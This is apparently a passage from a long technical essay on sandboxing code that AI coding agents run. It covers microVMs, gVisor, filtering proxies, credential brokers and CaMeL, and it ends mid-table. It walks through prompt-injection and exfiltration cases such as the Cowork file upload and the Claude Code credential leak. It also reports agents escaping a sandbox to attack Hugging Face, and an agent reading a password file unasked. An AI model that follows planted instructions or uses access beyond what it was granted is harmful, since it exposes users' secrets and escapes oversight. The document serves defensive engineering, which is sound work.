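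Amazon reported in 2020 that Firecracker could start an application in under 125 milliseconds with a stripped-down guest kernel. In the same tests, Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer, partly because it searched for devices that Firecracker does not have.

Starting a whole container takes longer than booting a kernel. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured startup times of 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata Containers and 2.4 for Firecracker. These figures come from the vendor of Edera, a commercial product compared with these systems in the tests, so they need independent confirmation.

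If those times are roughly right, an agent that made 200 calls, each in a new Firecracker container, would spend a total of 8 minutes waiting for containers to start. Keeping one machine for the session avoids nearly all of that wait, but whatever earlier commands leave behind is still there when later ones run. Harnesses that need a new sandbox for every command can use a lighter tool such as Sandlock or prepare machines in advance. Lambda keeps a pool of booted microVMs. The pool's average size has to equal the rate of new requests multiplied by the boot time, so with a boot time of 125 milliseconds, eight requests a second require an average of one spare machine.

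In 2020, Firecracker itself used about 3 MB of memory per virtual machine, while QEMU used 131 MB. For 64 agents on one server, each in its own machine, that is roughly 190 MB with Firecracker and 8.4 GB with QEMU. Neither figure includes the guest kernel, which uses part of the memory allotted to each machine. *Nanvix* (2026), a design for a smaller operating system, suggests that this part can be large, because a simple web server running on it needed about a tenth of the memory it needed in a small Linux machine.

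Disk and network access were Firecracker's weak points. In 2020 a guest could read small random blocks at 52 MB a second, though the hardware could manage about 1 GB a second. It received network data at about 15 Gbit/s, a third of the host's speed. Agache and colleagues expected to improve both. The 2020 network speed was already far above the 100 Mbit/s connection in the sales example, but the disk limit could slow a large build.

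System calls, the main source of overhead in gVisor, can be very fast in a virtual machine. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the simplest calls took 96 nanoseconds in a Kata-style machine and 404 in an ordinary container. The tests used protections against hardware leaks wherever untrusted code enters the host's kernel. These protections slow every system call in a container, but they slow a virtual machine only when the guest needs the host.

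#### Virtual machines inside rented ones

Many developers rent cloud servers, which are usually virtual machines themselves, so a virtual-machine sandbox running on one is nested. Only the cloud provider's software can use the virtualisation hardware directly, so each exit from the sandbox has to go through that software. Wu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which nesting cut the throughput of some programs by a factor of up to 4.3 and raised container start-up time by 114 per cent.

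The host can reduce the number of exits by allocating memory in blocks of 2 MB instead of 4 KB, but a program may use only a small part of each large block. In recorded runs of Claude Code, large blocks took up 23.3 per cent more memory on average than small ones. Wu and colleagues' alternative, ParaCell, finished agent tasks in a nested set-up an estimated 24.8 per cent faster than a Kata-style machine with small blocks, but only 1 per cent faster than one with large blocks. A developer with memory to spare can therefore avoid most of the slowdown by using large blocks.

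gVisor offers another way around the problem, because Systrap does not need virtualisation hardware. Its KVM mode does, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* warns that this mode runs poorly in nested machines.

### Two designs at Anthropic

When the model writes code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so the boundary has to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers apart. Anthropic trusted gVisor and seccomp, which capable attackers had been testing for years, and focused its review on the newer parts it had built around them. The drawbacks are that the file system lasts only for the session and the agent cannot work directly on files on the user's computer.

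Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, does need those files. It runs on the user's desktop, and Anthropic did not expect its users to judge shell commands, so it could not rely on approval prompts. The first version ran in a full virtual machine, using Apple's virtualisation software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. It can access only two folders on the host, the one the user selects and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the machine receives a limited token for each session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

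#### Moving the agent loop out

At first, the agent loop, which queries the model and requests actions, also ran inside the machine. Unlike in Claude Code, no process outside the sandbox could run a command unsandboxed.

But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine, so the agent can now respond when the machine crashes and help the user find the fault. The company says the change had little effect on security, because the machine still controls which files and connections the generated code can use. That is convincing for the generated code, but the loop now handles text from the model and its tools on the host, where the virtual machine would no longer help contain a flaw in the loop.

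Anthropic also moved the local tool servers, small programs that connect the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

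#### What the security team can no longer see

Many companies install monitoring software that watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. On a computer running Cowork, that software detects the virtual machine only as a single process and cannot inspect the files and programs inside. Companies evaluating Cowork asked why their software could not inspect the virtual machine's contents.

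The separation that confines the agent also hides its activity from monitoring outside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. If the sales script deleted the wrong files in the workspace, a security team might learn about it only from the log. Builders who choose a virtual machine need to record events at its boundary or send records out from inside. Records made inside are less reliable because code that takes over the guest kernel can falsify them.

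### What a second kernel leaves unchanged

A separate kernel prevents a script from using a flaw in the host's kernel to reach something it was never given, but the script can still use whatever it was given. If the harness copies the user's home folder into a microVM, the script can still read the private key. It can also read any password the harness passes in an environment variable.

Files shared from the host are just as exposed to damage. Anthropic says a compromised agent could still harm anything in Cowork's workspace folder. Users can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option would stop a faulty clean-up step from removing files, but a script that can write to a file can usually erase its contents. Like a seccomp supervisor that opens files, the code that shares the folder has to guard against links that lead outside it.

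A virtual machine does not stop the code inside it from using an open network connection. An attacker who cannot escape the guest can still send out every secret that the script can read. An outside researcher showed that files could leave Cowork through an address that Anthropic had approved. The PocketOS agent would have deleted the production database just as easily from a microVM if it had the same credential and network access to the hosting provider.

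## Network access, credentials and files that leave the sandbox

Many tasks need something from outside the sandbox. If some amounts in sales.csv are in euros, the script may need exchange rates from an online service. Once the harness opens that connection, seccomp, Landlock and a second kernel all let the traffic through. The builder then has to control what data passes over the connection, which credentials go with it, and what happens to the files the script leaves behind.

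### From no network to a filtering proxy

The simplest control is to give the sandbox no network. The harness can download the exchange rates itself, save them as rates.csv and let the script read that file. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, the containers OpenAI hosts for its shell tool start without outbound access. To allow it, an administrator has to list permitted domains for the whole organisation, and the developer has to name domains from that list in the request. However, the sandboxes OpenAI hosts for agent sessions have outbound access unless the developer changes the setting or inherits a stricter template. Someone who switches between the two products can easily assume the wrong default.

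Name lookups need restricting too, because the names can carry data out of the sandbox. To find a server's address, a program sends the server's name to a resolver, which may pass the name to a machine run by the domain's owner. NVIDIA therefore recommends allowing lookups only through designated resolvers. Those resolvers should also refuse names that are not on the list, since otherwise they would forward the data.

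An agent that installs packages needs some network access. A firewall can allow connections to listed numeric addresses and ports, but unrelated websites often share an address at a large hosting company, and services change their addresses without notice. Builders usually list host names instead, but whoever controls a domain can point its name at a machine inside the user's network, or at the metadata service that gives a rented cloud server its credentials. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the company's OpenShell sandbox for agents looks up names itself and rejects internal addresses that the policy does not declare. It refuses the range that contains the metadata service whatever the policy allows.

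A proxy can check much more than an address. It is a program outside the sandbox that receives each outgoing request, decides whether to permit it and makes the connection itself. For the sales script, a rule might contain these conditions:

```
program: /usr/bin/python3
host:    rates.example
port:    443
method:  GET
path:    /latest
```

When the script requests the rates, OpenShell first compares the host, port and calling program with the policy. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy cannot yet read the method (the kind of operation, such as `GET` for reading) or the path. It decrypts the request using a certificate that it created for this sandbox and that programs inside are set up to trust. It then checks the method and path, and sends the request on over its own encrypted connection if they match the policy. If the script tries to post data to the same server, the proxy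 refuses because the method does not match.

The path condition matters even for reading, because the server receives the address the program requests. If the rule allowed any path, the script could send sales figures to the server by putting them in the address.

This kind of proxy can distinguish a query from a deletion sent over the same connection, which seccomp and Capsicum cannot do, but only for protocols it can parse. In GraphQL, a query language for web services, reads and deletions may use the same path and differ only in the request body, so OpenShell has separate rules for GraphQL operations. For a database that uses its own protocol, OpenShell can restrict which programs connect but not which queries they send.

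Two of OpenShell's defaults are looser than a developer might expect. If a rule does not name a protocol, the proxy permits every method and path on the rule's host. If the rule does name one, the proxy starts in audit mode, which records violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA intends audit mode for learning what a program needs, and the developer has to switch to enforcement afterwards.

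The check on the calling program is also limited, because a policy that permits Python permits every Python script, including one that came with a malicious package. The check does stop a script from replacing a permitted program with its own. OpenShell records a fingerprint of each permitted program when it first encounters it, and refuses the connection if the file later changes.

When an agent requests a host that is not on its allowlist, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks the operator whether to allow it. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox. In its general guidance, NVIDIA's own security team recommends a fresh approval each time and describes "allow-once / run-many" as inadequate. The lasting approval saves the operator from repeated prompts, but code that arrives later can use it for something the operator never considered.

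### Credentials that the code never holds

Suppose the exchange-rate service requires an access key. If the harness puts the key in an environment variable, the script can print it or send it to any permitted server. A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to outgoing requests.

In OpenAI's version, the developer registers a domain, a label such as `API_KEY` and the secret value. Code in the container receives only a placeholder, which it puts in the request where the key should go. A separate program outside the container replaces the placeholder with the real key if the request is going to the registered domain. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar proxy on the user's machine. The sandbox's configuration specifies which requests the proxy should match and which header (a labelled line at the start of a request) it should write. The user stores the value for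 that header on the host.

A broker stops code from copying a key but not from using it. Any program in the sandbox can send a matching request, and the broker will add the key. If the request is an attacker's, the broker becomes a confused deputy. With a broker, the PocketOS agent would never have received the hosting provider's credential, but its deletion request would still have gone out with the credential attached. The broker therefore also needs rules about methods and paths. OpenShell, for instance, replaces a placeholder with the real credential only for the hosts, ports and paths in the service's profile.

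A service's reply can also expose a key. OpenAI's sample code sends a secret to a public test site that repeats the headers it receives. OpenAI states that the model does not see raw secrets, but a developer who builds a broker has to ensure this, either by removing the key from replies or by registering only services that do not repeat it.

The broker is part of the trusted computing base because it reads decrypted traffic and holds every key. It protects only credentials. The sales figures must be inside the sandbox for the script to total them, so only the network rules limit where the script can send them.

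### Two leaks at Anthropic

In the internal exercise of February 2026, Claude Code sent out a colleague's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher's email looked like an ordinary request for help, and the exercise involved no sandbox flaw. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

The failure rate was much higher than in the company's tests of prompt injection. On one outside benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so 96 per cent is not a general failure rate, but it does show that the benchmark figure is a poor guide to attacks that arrive through the user.

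After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team then added a marker string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

In the second case, Anthropic had restricted the network, but the files left through an allowed destination. PromptArmor, which sells security monitoring, demonstrated the attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release in January 2026. The company gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and another document containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for an analysis, the agent uploaded one of the confidential files to the attacker's Anthropic account without needing anyone's approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but Opus 4.5 also leaked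 customer records in a second test.

Cowork's virtual machine could reach only a short list of domains. The list had to include Anthropic's API because Cowork cannot work without querying the model. The API also accepts file uploads, and the attacker's instructions included a key for the attacker's account. The proxy let the request through because its destination was on the list. A log would have shown only a successful request to an approved service.

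Rules about methods and paths would have helped only if Cowork never needed to upload files. Otherwise a legitimate upload and a theft would differ only in which account received the file. Anthropic's fix checks the account. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes requests to the interface only if they carry the token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use a key from a document. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch material on the agent's behalf.

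Anthropic put the proxy inside the machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. However, code that took over the guest kernel could probably interfere with the proxy. A token check on the host would be harder for that code to reach, but it would need another way to establish where each request came from.

Anthropic learned that an allowlist entry is a grant of capability, because it lets the code use every function that anyone can reach at that domain. The company had thought of the list as a set of trusted destinations. Its servers were trustworthy and did what the request asked, but a stranger could have an account there. OpenAI's example allowlist for its shell tool includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. OpenAI warns developers to list only domains that attackers cannot use to receive data. This rules out many services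 that programmers use every day, unless a proxy limits the code to reading from them.

The two accounts differ on whether the flaw was new. Anthropic presents it as a risk it had missed. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in the claude.ai chat service, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. Anthropic concludes that the parts it built itself were the weakest. gVisor, seccomp and the virtual-machine software held, while its own allowlist proxy failed.

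In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation got out of their sandbox through an internal service they were permitted to use, then attacked Hugging Face.

### Files that act after the sandbox has closed

A script with no network access can still cause harm outside the sandbox by leaving a file for something else to run. Suppose the sales script may write anywhere in the project folder, and a hostile version adds a command to the project's test settings. The sandbox permits the write, and the script prints its total. When the developer later runs the tests from an ordinary terminal, the test program reads its settings and runs the command with all the developer's authority. The command can then read the private key and send it over the network.

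Every mechanism in the boundary worked here. The kernel checked a write to a permitted folder, and the boundary no longer existed by the time the command ran. Components on the host, outside the sandbox, read what the agent has written, a weakness that Fadilpašić (2026) drew attention to in July in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*.

Coding agents have many files of this sort. A hook is a command that the agent's software runs when an event occurs, such as the user submitting a prompt. Tool servers come with a command that starts them, and skills, which are packages of instructions for an agent, can include scripts. NVIDIA's security team warns that hooks and start-up commands often run outside the sandbox even when the agent's own commands run inside it. A poisoned hook in a shared code repository can affect everyone who downloads a copy.

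Untrusted code that can write outside the project can change Git or `curl` settings to redirect later traffic to an attacker's server. It can also put a fake `python` in the user's personal programs folder, which may run whenever the user types `python`.

A file can also influence an agent without containing code. Agents load instruction files and saved memories when they start, so an instruction injected into one of them is loaded again in every session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more working context between sessions, and suggests checking that material with a classifier at start-up.

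### NVIDIA's required controls

NVIDIA's guidance treats three controls as mandatory against prompt injection. NVIDIA bases this on its security team's experience of attacking such systems and has not published measurements of how much each control helps.

| Control | What it prevents | Who may make exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Sending out data, or giving an attacker remote control of the machine | The user, for each connection, unless the organisation forbids the destination |
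| Block writes outside the workspace | Planting commands in start-up files, or replacing programs | The user, except for sensitive paths that the organisation protects |
| Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Planting hooks and start-up commands that run outside the sandbox | Nobody; the user has to edit the file by hand |

The third control is the strictest because these files are often inside the workspace, where the agent can otherwise write freely. It is awkward to build because Landlock cannot exclude a file from a writable folder. The harness therefore needs another mechanism, such as a mount namespace in which the configuration files are read-only. The harness also has to stop the script from creating a configuration file where none exists.

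NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not make it mandatory. Without that block, as with Claude Code's defaults, a script can still leak a key that it can read, even with the network closed. Where a harness can easily block such reads, there seems to be little reason not to. NVIDIA also recommends using brokers for secrets, using a separate kernel, regularly clearing old sandboxes, and running the whole programming environment, including hooks and tool servers, inside the sandbox.

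That last recommendation addresses delayed execution more thoroughly than a list of protected files can, since any such list may miss a file that some tool runs. But the agent mainly produces code that somebody intends to run, and that code could contain a harmful line even if the harness protects every configuration file. Someone has to review the code before running it with full authority, or run it in a sandbox too.

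### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The Cowork leak could happen only because the agent had access to private files, read a document from a stranger and could communicate with the outside. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, labelled the case with the term for this combination, the "lethal trifecta".

Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. If the agent has no private data, there is nothing to steal, although an attacker may still use it against other systems. If it reads only material that the user wrote or trusts, an outsider can't give it instructions. If it can't communicate, hidden instructions may spoil its work, but nobody receives the data. An agent that sorts confidential letters can therefore run without network access, while a separate agent with no access to the letters browses the web.

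Many useful tasks combine private data, untrusted input and outbound communication. For example, a user may ask an agent to read a private mailbox containing invoices from strangers and email a summary to an accountant. Dividing the task into stages, as Sandlock allows, does not control what one stage passes to the next. A network proxy can check that the message and the mail service are permitted, but not where the text came from.

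### CaMeL: labels that travel with the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from. It builds on a pattern with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the contents of a document or message, and writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted material but cannot use any tools.

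Suppose a user asks an agent to email the amount due in invoice.txt to ana@example.com. The privileged model might write:

```
text = read_file("invoice.txt")
amount = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", text)
send_email(to="ana@example.com", body=amount)
```

An interpreter runs this program. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to another address, the instruction may influence the quarantined model, but the model can only return a value for `amount`. The program has no step that opens the customer list, and nothing in the invoice can add one. CaMeL doesn't prevent Ana from receiving a false amount.

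Fixing the steps in advance does not protect a step whose arguments come from the document. If the user asks the agent to send the customer list to the address on the invoice, an attacker who can alter the invoice can choose the recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks these records. The policy for `send_email` might block private data from being sent to anyone not permitted to read it, and the address from the invoice would fail that check.

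These records are called capabilities in CaMeL. Unlike capabilities in KeyKOS or seL4, they are labels on data, and the policy uses them to decide what the program may do with that data.

Like any monitor in Schneider's analysis, CaMeL has to enforce a stricter rule than an exact ban on information flow. It treats any value computed from private data as private, even if the value reveals nothing about that data. A strict mode also counts a value as dependent on private data if that data only decided which branch of the program ran. This closes more routes for leaks but also blocks more legitimate work.

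### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software, with instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), two injections succeeded in that evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, which is outside the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop. In the other, the benchmark counted an accurate quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack.

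Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but find much larger drawbacks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran 15 open-weight models, most of them small, through 13,935 attacks. Without a defence, 16.66 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, 20 attacks (0.14 per cent) did, 17 of them involving a single model. But the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present fell from 59.4 to 24.9 per cent, and each run used more than three times as much text. The small models often wrote programs that would not run, and one did so in 68 per cent of its runs.

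Xu and colleagues and *SecureClaw* (2026) both tested CaMeL against systems of their own, so their set-ups may not show it at its best. *SecureClaw* reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL also reduced task completion in tests by researchers with less stake in the result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points on a benchmark of industrial tasks, and a loss of 13.4 points for the two strongest of its five models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models write better programs, so the loss may continue to fall.

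Ordinary injections also succeed less often against better models. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.2 per cent of AgentDojo's existing attacks worked on an undefended agent using GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested attacks that give the agent false facts instead of instructions. For example, an attacker can write a message so that the model mistakes part of it for a second message from a trusted sender. The agent continues with the user's task, but acts on the attacker's data. Against the undefended agent, 49.1 per cent of these attacks succeeded.

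CaMeL's strict mode stopped all of the attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5 to 36.5 per cent. Its normal mode let 23.1 per cent of the attacks through. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug in the interpreter, which dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the policies had no labels to check. Garfinkel's work on Janus shows the same pattern of a sound idea with a flawed implementation.

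Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data policies. One agent read a database containing a planted instruction, and a second passed a summary to the third. The third mistook the summary for its user's request and sent private data to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using CaMeL in each agent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. No attacks succeeded once the researchers made agents send instructions and data through separate channels and preserve the labels.

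Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran the system with policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model; with policies on, every attack failed. Somebody has to write those policies for each tool. A user who tells an agent to do whatever a document says has also authorised whoever wrote the document to direct the agent.

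It is less clear that the approach helps an agent whose main tool is a shell. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate on shell commands modelled on CaMeL, with five language models and 200 combinations of attack and task for each. The gate did not measurably improve security, but it left out most of the original system, so the result applies only to this adaptation. One likely difficulty is that CaMeL's interpreter can track a value through the small programs it interprets, but not through a separate program that it starts. If the agent runs the sales script as a single command, the interpreter receives only the command and the printed total. The operating-system boundary around the script determines whether it can also open the private key.

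## Which properties an execution boundary for agent code needs

None of the mechanisms described so far prevents all four kinds of harm, so a builder has to combine several and check the result. Eleven properties are worth checking. Saltzer and Schroeder already recommended some of them, including checking every access, denying by default and keeping the mechanism small. Others matter more with agents, which constantly write new code, run much of it unattended and act on text from strangers.

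### Rules that code cannot avoid

The boundary should check every effect, so that code cannot bypass the rules to reach a file, a connection or another process. Ordinary programs rarely look for ways around the rules, but an agent that is blocked may try another way to finish its task. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent, which treated `cat` commands as safe and ran them without approval. Instructions hidden in a code repository led the agent to run a `cat` command that also downloaded and started a program.

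A builder can test this property with a script that tries one forbidden action in several ways, such as reading the private key by its full path, through a link, through a background service and through a second program. Every attempt should fail. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, argues that a security fix that works 99.99 per cent of the time is still a vulnerability, and an attacker who can retry automatically will soon reach the remaining 0.01 per cent.

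The test should also include forbidden operations at permitted destinations. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym's agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A check on the destination alone would have allowed all of its requests.

The boundary should deny by default, refusing anything its rules do not mention. Nobody can predict what an agent's next script will use, so a list of forbidden actions will miss some. After writing the rules, the builder can test this by creating a new folder and a new server that the rules do not mention, then checking that a script can use neither. The builder should repeat the test after every kernel upgrade, because Landlock does not restrict kinds of action that the ruleset does not declare.

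The component that enforces the boundary should be one that the code cannot change, stop or persuade. An agent can often edit the settings of the tools around it, and one that has read a hidden instruction may argue for an exception. In November 2026 Willison released three sandbox servers for a design in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and sends its code there to run. This protects the machine only if the agent has no other way to run code, such as an ordinary shell. A suitable test is a script that tries to kill the harness, edit the rules and extend its own timeout, and then attempts something forbidden.

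Restrictions should also apply to every process the code starts, and no process should be able to lift them. Agents run shells, package managers and test programs, which all start other programs. To test this, the builder can write a script that starts a shell, which starts Python, which then tries to open the private key. The script should also leave a process running in the background. The attempt to open the key should fail, and every process should stop when the harness ends the run.

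### Limiting and undoing damage

A boundary needs resource limits for each call and for the whole session, because one request to an agent can trigger hundreds of calls. The limits should cover elapsed time, processor time, memory, disk space, the number of processes and printed output. The builder can test the per-call limits with one script for each resource. To test the session limit, the builder can run 200 scripts that each stop just short of the per-call limit, and check that the harness halts the series before the end.

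The harness should be able to discard the code's changes, because it has no way to determine in advance which deletions the user wants. If it keeps those changes apart from the real files, as Sandlock does, the user can inspect them before merging. The builder can test this by running a script that adds, alters and deletes files, having the harness discard the changes, and checking that the original folder's checksums still match. The harness cannot take back a message or a request to another company's server once it has been sent, so it can only hold these until somebody approves them.

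### What goes in and what comes out

Secrets are absent if the code cannot find them anywhere inside the boundary, including in files, environment variables, open descriptors and the memory of a restored snapshot. An agent may look for secrets for innocent reasons. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a user asking for help logging in to GitHub and the agent reading the password file `~/.netrc` to save the user a step. The builder can test for exposed secrets safely by putting fake keys in the home folder and the harness's own environment, then running a script inside the boundary that searches for the keys and tries to print them.

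Anything that leaves the sandbox should count as untrusted, including printed text, files and error messages. The harness feeds printed text back to the model, which may follow instructions in it. Anthropic makes the same point about connectors to outside services, noting that a GitHub connector the company has audited can still load a project description that contains an attack.

Ordinary software can mishandle output too. In October 2026 Willison described a flaw that Parameter Labs had found in ChatGPT, which shows generated web pages in an isolated frame. The surrounding page accepted messages from that frame and inserted their contents into itself as HTML. After several more steps, an attacker could use this to read the private data of a signed-in user who opened a shared link. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

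A builder can test output handling with a script that prints an instruction to the agent, terminal control codes and a result in the wrong format. The harness should display or reject these without carrying them out. The model may still follow the printed instruction, so the builder should also check that this gives the model no new authority.

### When part of the boundary fails

An execution boundary should fail closed: when one of its components fails, the code loses access instead of gaining more. Borenstein, in *Building a Sandbox for AI Agents in YOLO Mode*, chose the opposite for his own development machine. If the filter that scans his agents' outgoing traffic stops working, the traffic passes through with a warning, because he would rather repair a stopped service than a stuck agent. This is defensible when a leak would do little harm. But an unattended agent keeps working during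 the outage, and hostile code that can crash the filter can then send out any data it has. To test whether a boundary fails closed, an operator can stop each proxy, filter and supervisor in turn, before and during a run, and check that requests fail.

The boundary should record the code's actions in a log that the code cannot alter. Nobody reads most agent code before it runs, so the log may be the only account of what happened. The log also has to reach someone who will act on it. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to an improvised message board in late May, but the company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server they were using. To test this, a builder can have a script perform a distinctive forbidden action and measure how long the alert takes to reach someone who can stop the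 run.

That person needs to be able to stop the code without relying on the agent's own tools. In an attack on Claude Code that Willison describes, the agent sometimes noticed that it had started malware and tried to end the process. The classifier that approves commands had allowed the malware to start but blocked the command to kill it.

Finally, the trusted computing base should be small, since a capable agent may look for flaws in every component it can reach. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a post in which the security company Trail of Bits warns that even giving a virtual machine a display adds code that an agent can exploit. No script can test this property. The builder has to list each component whose fault alone could expose the private key, then remove those the task does not need. The sales script needs no display, package manager or network device.

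### The mechanisms compared

In the table below, "yes" means the mechanism provides the property by design, and "setup" means it can provide the property if the builder configures it correctly. "Part" means the mechanism provides the property only in some cases or some versions.

| Property | Time and output limits | seccomp | Jail with Landlock | Capability system | Restricted interpreter | Separate kernel |
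|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every effect | No | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Part |
| Denies by default | No | Setup | Setup | Yes | Setup | Setup |
| Enforces from outside the code | Setup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Restricts child processes permanently | Setup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Limits each call and the session | Setup | No | No | Part | Setup | Part |
| Can discard effects | No | No | Setup | Setup | Setup | Setup |
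| Keeps secrets out | No | Part | Setup | Setup | Setup | Setup |
| Treats output as untrusted | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Closes on failure | No | Setup | Setup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records actions | No | Part | Part | Setup | Setup | Part |
| Has a small trusted computing base | No | No | No | Part | Part | Part |

The output row has no positive entry because output causes harm after it leaves the sandbox, so the harness has to provide this property itself.

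The column rates capability systems too favorably, since most agents are designed for Linux. A separate kernel is rated only "part" for checking effects because it protects the host but lets through whatever a shared folder or open connection allows. Restricted interpreters are also rated "part" because their rules do not cover native libraries.

### One hostile script under four boundaries

Suppose a doctored sales script prints the correct total and then tries to cause all four kinds of harm. It requests memory in an endless loop, reads the private key, deletes the work folder and uses the key to log in to another of the user's machines. Each attempt runs in a separate process, so one failure does not prevent the others. The table shows what the script can do under four boundaries.

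| Boundary | Exhaust resources | Read secrets | Change or destroy data | Act on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout of 10 seconds, nothing else | Yes, until the timeout, and afterwards through any surviving process | The private key and every other file the user can read | Anything the user can change | Yes |
| Jail with a system-call filter and no network | Yes, until somebody stops it | Only the sales figures | No | No |
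| Process with only the open file, an output pipe and a processor budget | Not processor time; memory may need its own limit | Only the sales figures | No | No |
| Virtual machine with the key mounted and the network open | Only the guest's share of the machine, for as long as it runs | The private key | Anything in the guest and in writable shared folders | Yes |

The timeout addresses only the endless loop, the least serious of the four, and the script may fill the machine's memory before the timeout expires.

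The script runs in the bubblewrap sandbox from the earlier example, with a seccomp filter added, so it cannot find the key or the rest of the work folder. But nothing stops the loop until the builder adds a timeout and a memory limit.

The process with only an open file gets a read-only descriptor for sales.csv, as under Capsicum or seL4. It cannot look up the key by name or request a connection. The loop stops when the process uses up its processor budget. On seL4 the process also needs a capability for any memory it uses, whereas under Capsicum the harness must set a separate memory limit. This boundary also needs a limit on elapsed time.

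The virtual machine has the most elaborate isolation of the four, but the script can steal and use the key without attacking that isolation, because the builder mounted the key and opened the network. In its documentation for deploying agents, Anthropic rates the isolation of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent only "with correct setup".

Under all four boundaries, the script can print a false total or an instruction addressed to the agent, so a person or another program has to check its output.

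### SandboxEval: testing a real configuration

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 tests for Linux systems that run code from language models. Nineteen cover access to information such as environment variables, running processes and lists of files, 17 cover changes to files and permissions, 8 cover communication with the outside, and 7 simulate damage such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine. Rabin and colleagues wrote the tests by hand in Python after small code-writing models had produced mostly unusable ones.

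The tests ran on Dyff, a platform that assesses AI systems and runs code submitted by outsiders. Dyff runs this code in a gVisor container under an ordinary user account, with read-only data, limits on time and resources, and no outside network access. The tests recorded the result of each action as accessed, denied or unknown.

Every attempt at outside communication and every simulated attack on the machine failed on Dyff. The code could write only to the system folders `/proc` and `/tmp`. But it could read the container's environment variables, some of which held keys and network addresses. Rabin and colleagues reviewed whether the container needed those variables. When they ran the tests on a research laptop without a sandbox, every form of outside communication worked, and so did the attempts to shut the machine down.

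The results show what Dyff's configuration allows but not how well it resists an attack. For safety, the tests often check a permission instead of carrying out the action, so a test that finds a file writable does not overwrite it. None of the 51 tests looks for unknown flaws in gVisor. A test is also labeled "denied" whenever it fails to return the expected result, so a broken test can make a boundary look secure. The laptop run partly rules this out, because the communication tests that failed on Dyff worked there. Builders who use the suite should also run it outside the sandbox to check that the tests work.

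### A scale for comparing sandboxes

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, gives builders a way to compare products. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 3 for how finely a builder can adjust it and a score from 0 to 4 for strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains the strength scores in more detail:

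| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
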